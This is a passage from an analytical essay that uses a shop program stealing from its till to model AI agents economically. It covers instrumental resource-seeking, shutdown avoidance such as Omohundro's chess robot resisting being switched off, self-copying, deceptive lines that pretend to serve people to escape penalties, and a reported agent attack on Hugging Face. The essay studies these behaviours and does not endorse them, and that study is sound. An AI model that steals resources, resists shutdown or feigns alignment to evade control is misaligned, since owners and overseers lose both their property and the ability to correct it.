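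Several parties can also have a claim on the same gain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes financial agents that depend on one company's language model, another's data, a third's digital wallet and the infrastructure of cloud providers. Suppose the company that supplies the shop program's language model takes a quarter of everything the program brings in. The developer then keeps 30 of the stolen 40, so a fine of 55 is now enough to deter him. The model company receives the other 10 without having decided anything. Fining that company would prevent the theft only if it could block the program or pressure the developer.

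*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) handles such chains by assigning each AI delegate to the person or other being whose welfare it is supposed to serve. A separate term measures the loss when the delegate's objective departs from that welfare. This approach requires the modeler to state whom the machine works for, whereas writing a payoff function directly into the machine leaves that open. The modeler still has to base the assignment on who controls the program and who gets the money.

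### Creators who are hidden or gone

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps operating, or may hide behind shell companies. Either way, a court has nobody to fine, but the consequences for the model differ. A hidden owner still collects the money, so his payoff still explains what the program does. If investigators can trace him in only half of the cases that the shop owner detects, the condition becomes

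40 ≤ 0.5(5 + 0.5F)

and the necessary fine doubles to 150. If they can never trace him, only the relaunch cost of 5 is left to deter him.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes making owners identifiable before anything goes wrong, by having people deploy capable agents through a special kind of company whose owners would be liable up to the value of their stake. This would solve the problem of tracing owners, but the problem of limited wealth would remain, because an owner with a stake of 30 would generally face the same ceiling on liability as the developer with 30 in the bank. The paper notes that owners can sometimes be held liable beyond that limit under existing legal doctrines.

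Some creators may give up ownership on purpose. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that people will program an AI system to do their bidding, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. Such a creator still receives a payoff, in services instead of cash, but no longer bears the liability that went with it. Fagan adds that untaxed programs could undercut taxed ones offering the same service, so hidden ownership might spread.

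Fagan would let someone else take ownership of an untraceable program. If it runs on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, that user would generally become the owner. If it runs in the cloud, the owner would be the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. Where taking over costs more than it is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty. The new owner would receive the program's future income and could lose it, which would restore the incentives in the deterrence condition. Nobody would pay for any harm the program did before the takeover.

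If a program's owner is really gone, the program has no owner's payoff to inherit until someone takes over. Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of its ownership were lost, it would go on doing all of this. No one outside the model would receive the surplus, so every outcome would have the same value and the deterrence condition would again be 0 ≤ 0. The newsletter would still have to pay for its servers and would stop if it ran out of money.

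## Why would a need for resources give a machine a payoff?

The second answer starts from the newsletter's server bill. An AI system needs compute, or processing power, to run, and compute uses energy and costs money. This need can give a machine a payoff if the machine has a goal and plans ahead, because more resources will usually help it achieve that goal, whatever it is. The need alone is not enough, since a delivery van needs fuel but no economist would model it as gaining from a full tank.

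Suppose training has left the shop's program with a payoff function that counts one point for each customer who gets a reply to an email, and nothing else. Several hundred customers are waiting, and 1 in cash buys enough compute to answer one of them. The untraceable 40 would let the program answer 40 more customers, so g is 40, though the owner would rather have the money.

### A means to almost any goal

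Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals are harmless. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, so its goal gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play better, and its goal doesn't count the harm to whoever had them before.

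The word "drive" suggests an appetite, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the term unintended instrumental actions. His term suits the shop's program, which gets no points for holding money and would take the 40 only to spend it on replies. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also derives the interest in resources from other goals. A system that maximizes expected utility develops subgoals about resources because more resources usually make better outcomes possible.

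In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes "almost any goal" more precise by representing an unknown goal as a utility function drawn at random, with no bias toward any outcome. Suppose one option lets an agent choose later between outcomes x and y, while another leads only to z. Each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the first option has a two-thirds chance of being better. If the second option led only to x, the first would be at least as good for every possible goal, because the agent could still choose x.

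A gift of money is like this, since it adds options and removes none. Stealing money is different, because the program can lose its place in the shop for it. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options, so predicting an agent's choice often requires knowing something about its goal. He expects predictions to be better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which the program in the shop doesn't have.

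### When taking resources is the best strategy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. They split the world into regions. An agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in each depends on the resources it puts there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the largest total value. They ask what the agent will do in a region whose state doesn't affect that total.

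They illustrate the model with a world made of bits. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent gets a point for each 1 in region A and nothing for region B. Region A contains the bits 0, 0 and 1. If the agent uses only region A, it can burn one 0 and use that energy to change the other to a 1, which leaves it with two points. If it burns two bits in region B instead, it can change both 0s and finish with three points.

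The theorem generalizes this example. Let U₁ be the value that the agent can achieve elsewhere with the resources from a region, and U₀ the best it can do without them. Let Δu be the most that the state of the region itself could matter to the agent. Every optimal strategy then involves extracting resources from the region if

U₁ − U₀ > Δu

and if the extraction pays for itself, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. In the example, U₁ − U₀ is 3 − 2 = 1 and Δu is zero. If the resources would make no difference elsewhere, taking them is still among the optimal strategies, but so is leaving them alone.

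The left side is the useful part for a principal-agent model. It is the gain g, which the theorem derives from the agent's goal, whereas the models of AI agents in the first section assumed what the agent had at stake. For the shop's program, g is the 40 extra replies. A larger compute budget would not reduce g as long as customers were still waiting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point against the suggestion that powerful machines would leave people alone because space contains plenty of energy. A machine that can use energy from both space and Earth will take both, unless collecting the second uses more than it yields.

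An agent that cares enough about a region may not strip it of resources, but it may still change it. If the agent in the example gave some weight to 1s in region B, it would change or burn the 0s there until at most one was left, whatever the inhabitants of region B preferred. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that settle for a good enough result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic system can compute the best strategy, and that their model can't be used to predict when a system with limited foresight would begin to act this way.

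The model also omits threats to the agent itself, and this omission matters more for deterrence. The agent is not part of the world it acts on, so nothing can damage the agent or switch it off unless the modeler adds a special rule. The theorem therefore accounts for g but not for the continuation value V.

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that this omission undermines the conclusion. A real AI system depends on power plants, chip factories and technicians, and it may not fully understand any of them, so it could destroy something it needs by seizing resources. Its safest course may be to look after the people who keep it running. Neyer, who worked on data-center reliability at Google, reports that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably is very hard. Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, replies that this is a good argument against suddenly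 killing people but not against gradually automating their work. While the dependence lasts, though, a machine with a goal has something to lose by harming the people it depends on.

### Gans's reluctant paperclip maker

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades with people when trade gets it more resources than force would, and otherwise takes what it can. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) asks how an agent could gain the power to take resources by force. He studies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

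In Gans's model, people differ in strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. The program starts with a strength of 0 and no resources. Its payoff depends only on the resources it can use for paperclips, and strength is just a way to get them. If it raises its strength to y at a cost of c(y), the amount left for paperclips is

R(y) − c(y)

where R(y) is the total that everyone weaker than y owns. Suppose that people own 10 units altogether, spread evenly, so that R(y) = 10y. If c(y) is 4y², more strength always brings in more than it costs. The program goes all the way to y = 1, takes all 10 units, and has 6 left after paying for its strength. If c(y) is 10y², the extra cost catches up with the extra gain at y = 1/2. The program stops there with 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the stronger half of the population keeps its property.

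The program can gain strength only by spending resources it has already taken, so its first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose it would begin by persuading people or trading with them. The program must also be able to use what it takes. Paperclip production requires certain metals, so wood is worthless to the program until it learns to make paperclips from wood or turn wood into metal. In the model, it spends resources on such research until one more unit spent would give it only one more unit to use.

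So far the paperclip program has improved itself. Gans then assumes that an AI system can improve only by switching on other systems with specialized goals, and that to become stronger it must switch on one that specializes in gaining power. He bases this on the usual economic case for the division of labor, which he expects to apply to thinking as well. But the program would then face the same problem people face when they switch it on, because the specialist would be stronger than the program, have a different goal and have a use for everything the program owns.

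Suppose the program can get 2 units of resources by trade and make paperclips from them. If it switches on the specialist in gaining power, the specialist will take the 2 units and use them to become even stronger. The program would then make no paperclips instead of a few, so it leaves the specialist off. It will still switch on a research helper, because the helper can't seize anything and depends on the program for supplies. By the same reasoning, the research helper won't create a specialist in gaining power either.

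The program might try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of handing over everything it acquires. Gans answers that the specialist could never be sure its job was over. It would keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources the program wanted for paperclips. He concedes that the argument fails if a system can improve itself without creating a separate one and still keep its original goal. In that case the earlier calculation applies, and the program becomes as strong as best serves its goal.

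Exact copies are a difficult case for the model because their goals may not differ. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an AI system could confidently share control with a copy if its goal is that all copies together help their users. If its goal is to be the one that helps them, each copy would be a rival. In comments on Neyer's essay, Ngo expects that an AI system would trust its copies far more than it trusted the rest of the world, while Aaro Salosensaari thinks it might prefer a limited subroutine whose goal it could verify.

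Even if Gans is right, his result shows only that a machine would avoid creating helpers it can't control. The shop's program already handles the cash, so it can keep 40 of it without a helper.

### Compute in place of a wage

*How to Count AIs* describes an AI agent's need for resources as a hard constraint rather than a preference. It compares compute to food, since a person can do nothing without food and an agent can do nothing without compute. But extra meals add little to a person's thinking, while extra compute lets an agent reason for longer, remember more and run more copies of itself at once. Permissions, such as a license to operate heavy machinery, also count as resources. Whoever controls these resources has leverage over the agent, and the paper's plan for companies run by AI relies on that leverage.

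AI systems do not usually receive a wage, and they work because training has disposed them to. On this argument, a modeler can keep the standard model's equations and replace the wage with compute. The agency rent is then the compute an agent receives beyond what its task requires and can use for its own purposes.

In the shop, the owner now gives the program 10 units of compute per period. Ordering stock uses 6 units and earns the program no points. The program can use the other 4 to answer customers, so its surplus s is 4 replies per period. With δ = 0.9, its continuation value V is 40, as the manager's was, and with p = 0.5, the threat of shutdown again deters gains of up to 18. Skipping the stock orders for one period would save 6 units, enough to answer 6 more customers, which isn't worth the risk. The program takes the cash because it would buy 40 replies, more than the threat can deter.

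The calculation depends on the program having a use for the spare 4 units. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, states that one must always pay for an agent who consumes real resources. The owner does pay for the 6 units, but they are an operating cost, like fuel for the van, and the money goes to a cloud company. If she supplied exactly 6 units and let the program use them only for ordering stock, the program would receive no rent. She can limit how the program uses its compute, whereas a manager can spend his wage as he likes. That limit would save her money, but it would also remove the program's reason to avoid dismissal.

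The program's loss from a shutdown also depends on what replaces it. Its payoff function counts customers who get a reply, whoever sends it. If the owner would replace it with an equally diligent program, the customers would get the same replies and V would be zero. Shapiro and Stiglitz's worker likewise loses nothing when fired if he can immediately get an identical job, though here the job goes to a replacement. V is 40 only if nobody else would have answered those customers, or if the payoff function counts only the program's own replies. An economist who writes "the agent loses its compute" into a model has to decide which of these cases the phrase describes.

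### Useful, necessary or valued for itself

When a task has an end, resources can be useful for a machine's goal even if the machine doesn't need them to keep itself running and doesn't value them. Suppose the owner gives a program 100 emails to answer overnight and deletes the program at dawn. Its payoff function counts only these replies, and it has enough compute to write 80 of them.

If resources are useful to the program only for this task, the untraceable 40 is worth only 20 to it, because it has no use for the rest. Money is worth nothing to it after the last reply.

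Because the program needs compute to continue, the owner can work out what a shutdown would interrupt. If she shuts it down after 50 replies, it loses the 30 that its budget still covered, but once it has answered everyone, it loses nothing and has no reason to resist. Her threat is weakest just before the budget runs out, when the program has almost nothing left to lose and could still gain 20 from the cash.

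A program that valued resources for themselves would get one point of payoff for every unit in its account, so it would gain 40 from the cash at any hour, even with every email answered. Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect such a program, so a modeler who assumes one needs separate evidence, such as a training process that rewarded the program for its balance.

The distinction matters most at the end of a job. On his last day, the manager no longer fears dismissal but can still spend whatever he steals. A program that values resources for themselves would also still gain from stealing at that point, but one that values them only for a bounded task gains nothing from stealing once the task is done.

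However, a short life does not guarantee a bounded goal. Suppose the program still faces deletion at dawn, but its payoff function counts every customer who gets a reply during the coming year. It could use the 40 to pay another service in advance to answer 40 customers, which would raise its payoff by the full 40. Threatening to shut the program down would have little effect, since it already faced deletion.

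Bostrom doubts that a bounded goal would reliably limit a machine's demand for resources. As Gans relates his argument, a machine that has to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has done so. It might go on making more, or build ever better equipment for counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100, that the machine is 99 per cent sure of its count, and that each recount finds and corrects half of any remaining error. The first recount is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. The machine never stops if its payoff function deducts nothing for recounts, but it stops after the third if the function deducts 0.1 for each one.

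LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a more extreme exception, an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The recount example suggests that a small charge may be enough when the task is bounded. It is less effective when the goal is open-ended, because the program will keep acquiring compute as long as another reply is worth more than the charge.

### A machine that does not mind stopping

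If the shop's program is indifferent to whether it keeps running, extra compute would seem to be worth nothing to it, and cutting off its compute would be no penalty.

A planner that is indifferent to its own survival can still lose by stopping. The program gets no points for running, but if it stops while 50 customers are waiting and nobody else will answer them, it loses the points it would have earned by replying. Tarsney quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *How to Count AIs* likewise says that an agent need not care about its existence or fear a sanction, as long as it can recognize that it will fail without resources.

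This reply works only if the payoff function depends on later events and the program can predict how its resources will affect them. A program whose payoff depends only on its current output has no reason to secure compute for later. A conventional chess program aims at a later event, the end of the game, but it considers only moves on the board, so it can't plan to get a faster computer or disable an off switch. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, expresses doubt that Omohundro's account applies to existing kinds of AI. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because he assumes it is powerful enough to consider actions outside the game.

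A planner that would benefit from resources may still decline to take them. Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that resources would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue those resources. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. If the program's payoff function deducted 50 points for theft, taking the 40 would leave it 10 points worse off, and the owner would not need to threaten it.

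Thorstad thinks language models may have something like these other values. He told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. Its answer was no, on moral grounds. A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with access to a till, but the exchange illustrates how a system can take account of considerations that its stated goal leaves out.

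His main target is the prediction that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. That prediction holds only if they pursue resources to an extreme degree, whatever the harm to others. A principal-agent model needs only the much weaker assumption that the program is better off with the 40 than without it, after counting everything else in its payoff function.

The automated newsletter doesn't meet even this standard. It follows fixed instructions and forecasts nothing, so running out of money would end it without making it worse off. If it has a payoff at all, the payoff might come from which programs get copied, since it can't come from planning.

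## Does copying favour machines that seek resources?

The newsletter program can copy itself even though it can't plan. Suppose its author released two versions, and both usually end the month with some subscription money left over. One version leaves the money in its account. The other contains a line of code that spends it on a new server and installs a copy of the program there, including that line. After a few years, nearly every running copy will descend from the version that buys servers. An economist who looked only at the survivors could describe them as if they valued income, even though none of them compares outcomes.

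This process is selection, which needs variants, copies that resemble their originals, and differences that affect how many copies each variant leaves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that selection doesn't need DNA or cells. *AI and Evolution*, a summary of a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, describes the same pattern in business, where firms imitate successful competitors and unsuccessful ones disappear.

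The as-if reading doesn't specify what a payoff function contains, but selection gives a reason to expect particular contents. A modeler can use the number of copies a variant leaves as its payoff, much as biologists use offspring. Resources then count only if the program turns them into copies. A variant that stole 40 and left it in an account would become no more common than an honest one. The payoff also belongs to the whole line of copies, not to any single copy. A copy that spends everything it has on ten new copies and then shuts down therefore does very well by this measure.

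Penalties also work differently on a program that doesn't look ahead. The manager stays honest because he expects to lose his job if he steals, but the program's code determines whether it steals, so a penalty matters only by reducing the number of thieving copies in the next period. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, calls such agents mechanical and writes that their bad principles "need to be selected out". Selection can also make a population worse even when no agent in it changes. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows that the average rate of unauthorized copying can rise above a certified limit while each agent's own rate stays fixed, because the agents with high rates become more common.

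### What a copy costs

Suppose many shops now run the program, and each copy uses its surplus to pay for new copies in other shops. A copy earns a surplus s of 4 per period, and a new copy costs c. An honest copy can therefore buy s/c new ones, and the honest line grows each period by a factor of

1 + s/c

Another variant also takes an untraceable g = 40 each period. With probability p = 0.5 the shop owner notices, removes the copy and recovers everything it earned or stole in that period. If she doesn't notice, the copy has s + g to spend. On average, the thieving line grows by a factor of

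(1 − p)[1 + (s + g)/c]

Theft spreads through the population if this is the larger factor, which happens when

g > (c + s)p/(1 − p)

If a copy costs 50, the right-hand side is 54, so stealing 40 is not enough. Each period, the honest line multiplies by 1.08 and the thieving line by 0.94. If a copy costs 10, the right-hand side is 14, and the honest line multiplies by 1.4 and the thieving line by 2.7. A population that starts with one thief for every thousand honest copies then has a majority of thieves after 11 periods. The two lines grow equally fast when a copy costs 36. Below that cost, theft spreads even if the money in the till and the owner's vigilance stay the same.

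When a copy is removed, its line loses only the cost of replacing it, c, and one period's surplus, s. Honest copies win when (1 − p)g < p(c + s). In the first section, an owner who recovers stolen money could deter the manager when (1 − p)g ≤ pδV, where δV is the discounted value of keeping the job. Here c + s replaces δV, and the discount factor drops out because nobody is looking ahead. Higher pay is therefore a much weaker protection. With δ = 0.9, one more unit of surplus per period adds 9 to what the manager stands to lose but only 1 to c + s.

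Recovering the money matters even more than it did with the manager. If a copy spends its takings on new copies before the owner notices, she removes one thief but not its offspring. The thieving line then grows by (1 − p) + (s + g)/c, and theft spreads whenever

g > pc

Theft spreads if it brings in more than 25 when a copy costs 50, or more than 5 when a copy costs 10, so a theft of 40 spreads in both cases. When a copy costs 10, it would spread even if detection were certain, because the line would lose one copy and gain four.

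The calculation assumes that a program can always find another shop to copy itself into. As vacancies run out, placing another program costs more, so c rises. If the owner recovers the money, theft stops becoming more common once c passes 36. Cheap copying is most dangerous in a new market, where most shops don't yet have a program.

### When one detection exposes every copy

So far, detecting a theft by one copy has not affected copies in other shops. But copies share their code, so an owner who catches one stealing can warn everyone else. Suppose that in each period there is a 0.5 chance that somebody detects a theft and every shop removes the thieving variant. With c = 10, the number of thieving copies grows by a factor of 5.4 in a period without detection and falls to zero in a period with it. The average growth factor is still 2.7, but the variant has only one chance in 1,024 of surviving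 ten periods.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a better measure for this situation, the average logarithm of a line's growth factor. Growth compounds, so the line with the highest average comes to dominate. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a line that risks complete removal in every period eventually dies out, however much it steals before then.

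The removal must be nearly complete, however. If a tenth of the thieving copies escape each recall, the two growth factors are 5.4 and 0.54, and their geometric mean of about 1.71 still exceeds the honest line's 1.4. Shared detection holds theft back only if each recall removes more than about 93 per cent of the thieving copies. Even then, a programming error could later produce a new thieving line, which the owners would also have to catch.

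### Machines that people buy

The programs in these shops pay for their own copies, but selection can also operate when people buy every machine and can unplug it. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model selection in a competitive market with no theft or escape. Profit-seeking firms use machines to make goods for people and more machines. Each machine consists of software and hardware that lasts one period. The supply of electricity is fixed, and the firm decides how much electricity e its machine receives. The machine then makes f(e) units of output, which the software divides according to a single number h. The first h units become new machines that carry the same software, and people get the rest.

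Suppose that f(e) = 4e/(1 + e) and that there are 100 units of electricity. People get the most when there are 100 machines with one unit each. Each machine makes 2 units of output, uses 1 to replace itself and leaves 1 for people. The efficient software therefore has h = 1. At the other extreme, 300 machines get a third of a unit each. Each makes 1 unit of output, all of which goes into replacing itself, so people get nothing.

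Ely and Szentes ask whether a few machines with slightly different software can invade a market in its efficient state. They call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if no such variant can multiply faster than the machines already there. Market clearing makes each established machine replace itself exactly once, so a variant invades if it leaves more than one copy on average.

If buyers know the software of every machine, they can pay different prices for different values of h. In the example, goods, electricity and efficient machines all sell for 1 per unit. Suppose a machine with h = 1.5 appears and buyers will pay nothing for its kind. A firm that gives it one unit of electricity pays 1 and gets half a unit of goods and one and a half machines that it can't sell. It loses 0.5, and no other amount of electricity would make the machine profitable, so the firm leaves it unplugged. Theorem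 1 states that efficient equilibria of this kind exist and are evolutionarily stable. They depend on the variant's low price. If every machine sold for 1 whatever its software, a firm would earn as much from machines as from goods and would give the variant as much electricity as any other machine. The variant would then spread even though everyone knew its software.

If buyers know nothing about the software, there can be only one price. A machine with h = 1.5 gets its unit of electricity and leaves one and a half copies, so the number of such machines grows by half each generation. Theorem 2 states that, in this case, the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium is one where machines make only machines. No variant can invade it because each machine gets only enough electricity to produce one unit of output, so it can't leave more than one copy.

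Their main theorem concerns the case in between. Before buying a machine, a buyer sees a reading of how many machines its producer made, with a random error between −a and a. Efficient machines make exactly one, so their readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. A reading above 1 + a exposes a variant. Ely and Szentes take the worst case for the variant, in which exposure destroys all its offspring. The average number of copies that survive is then

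h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The table gives this number for a = 0.1 and errors that become steadily rarer toward either end of the range.

| Copies made (h) | Chance of exposure | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.0037 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.9188 |

A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies dies out, while one that makes 1 per cent too many spreads. Halving a small deviation halves the extra copies but cuts the chance of exposure to a quarter, so some deviation is always small enough for the machine to spread. Better monitoring only makes that deviation smaller. Theorem 3 therefore states that, however precise the readings are, the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium again leaves nothing for people.

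The theorem depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, so errors close to the limit are very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with h = 1.01 would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure and leave about 0.96 surviving copies. The worst-case argument would then no longer show that it spreads. The theorem also depends on buyers having little information. They pay the same for every reading in the normal range because they believe all the machines on sale are efficient, and they see only one reading per machine. A buyer who could average 400 readings from the same line would easily notice a deviation of 1 per cent.

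The theorem also doesn't establish how fast a deviation spreads. In the example, the most successful deviation multiplies by about 1.005 per generation under the worst-case treatment, so it would need about 140 generations to double its share. With errors a tenth as large, it would need about 14,000. Ely and Szentes assume that people can't rewrite the software, that machines always copy it and that no regulator intervenes. People might change at least one of these conditions if their society's consumption fell over 140 generations. Still, the model shows that a machine can take resources from people even when neither the machine nor any firm gains by it. The firms maximize profit, and the machine only follows its number h.

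### Machines that police one another

Chassang removes people from the market and asks whether the machines could discipline one another. In his farming game, AI agents grow either barley or hops and meet in pairs. If both agree to trade, they can brew beer. Each agent then sends some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. A fixed number of farms fails each period, and the surviving agents take them over in proportion to what they invested. People write each agent's initial principles, which Chassang calls its constitution, and have no influence afterwards.

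An agent that sends half its beer to people invests only half as much as a selfish one, so its principles spread more slowly. Generous agents can defend themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones, since no agent can brew alone. Chassang assumes that agents can read each other's constitutions before they decide.

Refusing selfish partners is not enough to make generosity last. Suppose every agent shares its beer and trades only with agents that share. A lenient variant that shares but trades with everyone loses nothing, because nobody refuses to trade with it. Lenient agents can therefore become common by chance, and selfish agents can then find partners. Adding a rule against trading with lenient agents leaves the same weakness, since nobody penalizes an agent for dropping that rule. Chassang proves that no finite series of such rules is evolutionarily stable. A rule that refers to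 itself is stable if it requires agents to trade only with those whose principles, including this rule, are at least as strict as their own. An agent that weakens any of its principles then loses all its trade with the majority.

This protection works only against a few invaders. If the strict agents share half of their beer, selfish agents grow faster than strict ones once they exceed a third of the population, so strict agents can take back a selfish population only after they exceed two thirds of it. Chassang considers a finite population in which agents occasionally switch type at random, with equal chances in both directions. When switches are very rare, a population of 11 spends about one part in 1,025 of its time in the strict state, and larger populations spend even less.

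Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic agent, which behaves selfishly while its own type is in the minority. Once its type has a large enough majority, it starts to share and to refuse other types. If the maximum share is one half, its type must make up at least two thirds of the population before it shares anything. Chassang proves that when switches are rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half of its time in the pragmatic state.

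He then ran the game with OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Forty farms changed hands each round. All farms in a run started with the same constitution, and he repeated each run ten times.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
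| Also refuse selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse lenient partners | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version of the strict rules | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking of the shares agrees with the theory, but refusing lenient partners as well as selfish ones brought people no detectable increase in beer, because the farms made so much less. Farms also became less generous over time under every constitution. By the last twenty rounds, those that had started with any of the first three constitutions were sending people only about 6 per cent of their beer.

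Selection was probably not the only cause of the decline. In each round, every farm had a one-in-four chance that the language model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. The model also revised every constitution as a whole. A constitution could hold at most ten principles and was the farm's only memory of which seeds grew well, so notes about seeds could displace a principle about sharing even if generous farms had expanded as fast as selfish ones. A run that assigned vacant farms at random would show how much of the decline was due to selection.

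Agents can spread techniques and beliefs without copying themselves. Chassang compares the game with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared techniques through a message board, along with one agent's mistaken belief about how their task was scored, but the published reports don't suggest that they made full copies of themselves. If selection acts on notes that agents read and repeat, a modeler has to explain which notes spread, and that may depend little on whether the agents themselves survive.

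### When self-reliance replaces service

Unlike Chassang, Lo and Zhao study machines that need people. A line of AI systems that share code and infrastructure can fail all at once and may need people to restore it. In Lo and Zhao's model, each copy either spends part of its resources on a service to people, which they call aligned behavior, or spends everything on making more copies. A service that benefits people in general doesn't help its own line compete, because other lines share any advantage that comes from healthier or richer people. The service helps the line only if people restore the copies that served them and leave the others.

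Serving people then works like insurance. A line pays for it in normal times and collects after a failure. Suppose there is a chance q of a failure in each generation, the service costs a fraction k of a copy's resources, and people restore a serving copy with probability t and any other copy with probability 1 − t. Let A/H be the line's own capacity to restore its copies, divided by the capacity that people offer. If people offer no rewards apart from restoration, selection favors a line in which the proportion of serving copies is

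q/k − (1 − q)[(1 − t) + A/H]/(2t − 1)

or zero if this is negative, or one if it exceeds one. The formula applies when t is greater than one half.

With q = 0.02 and k = 0.1, people who always judge correctly can sustain a proportion of 20 per cent. If they judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, the proportion falls to about 15 per cent, and below about 86 per cent accuracy it is zero. Self-reliance also lowers the proportion. Once a line can restore about a fifth as much as people can, selection favours no service at all, even if people always judge correctly.

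These figures assume that the line's restoring capacity uses none of its resources. Lo and Zhao also let the line choose between serving people and putting resources into its own backups. Suppose people judge correctly 95 per cent of the time and service still takes a tenth of a copy's resources. Each unit of resources put into service then brings nine times H in extra restoration after a failure. Selection favors service and no backups while backups bring less than that per unit, but switches abruptly to backups and no service once they bring more. With q = 0.05, the proportion of serving copies then drops from about 45 per cent to zero. Dependence on human help can also weaken without new technology, since a growing number of copies may have to share a fixed amount of help.

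People could instead control copying directly by limiting the copies of systems they judge to be self-directed. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a tenth of these judgments are wrong. Really serving people reduces a line's growth by 10 per cent, and convincingly pretending to serve them reduces it by 15 per cent. Lines that really serve people grow fastest only if the penalty removes between roughly 12 and 56 per cent of a line's copies. Selfish lines grow faster under a weaker penalty. A stronger one favours pretenders, because they lose no copies, while lines that really serve people lose too many to mistaken judgments.

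The benefits of control may also fade once control ends. If people then treat all copies alike, and serving copies leave 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than selfish ones, the ratio of serving to selfish copies falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations.

Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of quantities such as q and A/H. They also find that selection can be slow. In three simulated cases, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the behavior that selection favored. They assume an AI generation lasts between three months and a year. Until selection has had that long to work, a machine's behavior depends mostly on what its designers gave it, and a modeler can't use selection to justify the machine's payoff function.

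### Breeding and wild evolution

Hendrycks expects selection to act on AI systems through competition between companies and between armed forces. An organization that deploys a more effective system gains on its rivals, and others copy its choice. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine*, he argues that this process will give AI systems the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation typical of evolved creatures.

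The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the wild, no one decides which animals reproduce, and an animal that takes food from others may leave more offspring. A breeder decides in advance which traits to select, and may choose docility. Boudry and Friederich think the development of AI resembles breeding, because people with foresight choose which systems to build on and which to abandon. They see no reason to assume that such selection favours selfish machines, even in a ruthless market.

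The shop example partly supports them. Suppose the developer makes a new copy only when a shop owner orders one. Stolen money then buys the program no copies, and every theft that is discovered loses it orders, so theft can't spread, whether a copy costs 50 or 10. Theft could spread if the developer collected the stolen money and used it to expand, but then the program's payoff would really be the developer's.

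Breeders can select only for what they can observe. The firms in Ely and Szentes's market act as breeders when they choose which machines to buy and which to plug in, and the efficient market still fails because their readings contain errors. The breeders in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) face a harder task, because AI systems design their own successors and people decide only how much computing power each system's line receives. A designed successor may have little in common with its parent, unlike one produced by small, random biological mutations. Harris shows that under these conditions the population's fitness, meaning the resources it earns, need not rise at all. It does approach the highest level within reach if that level is finite and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself.

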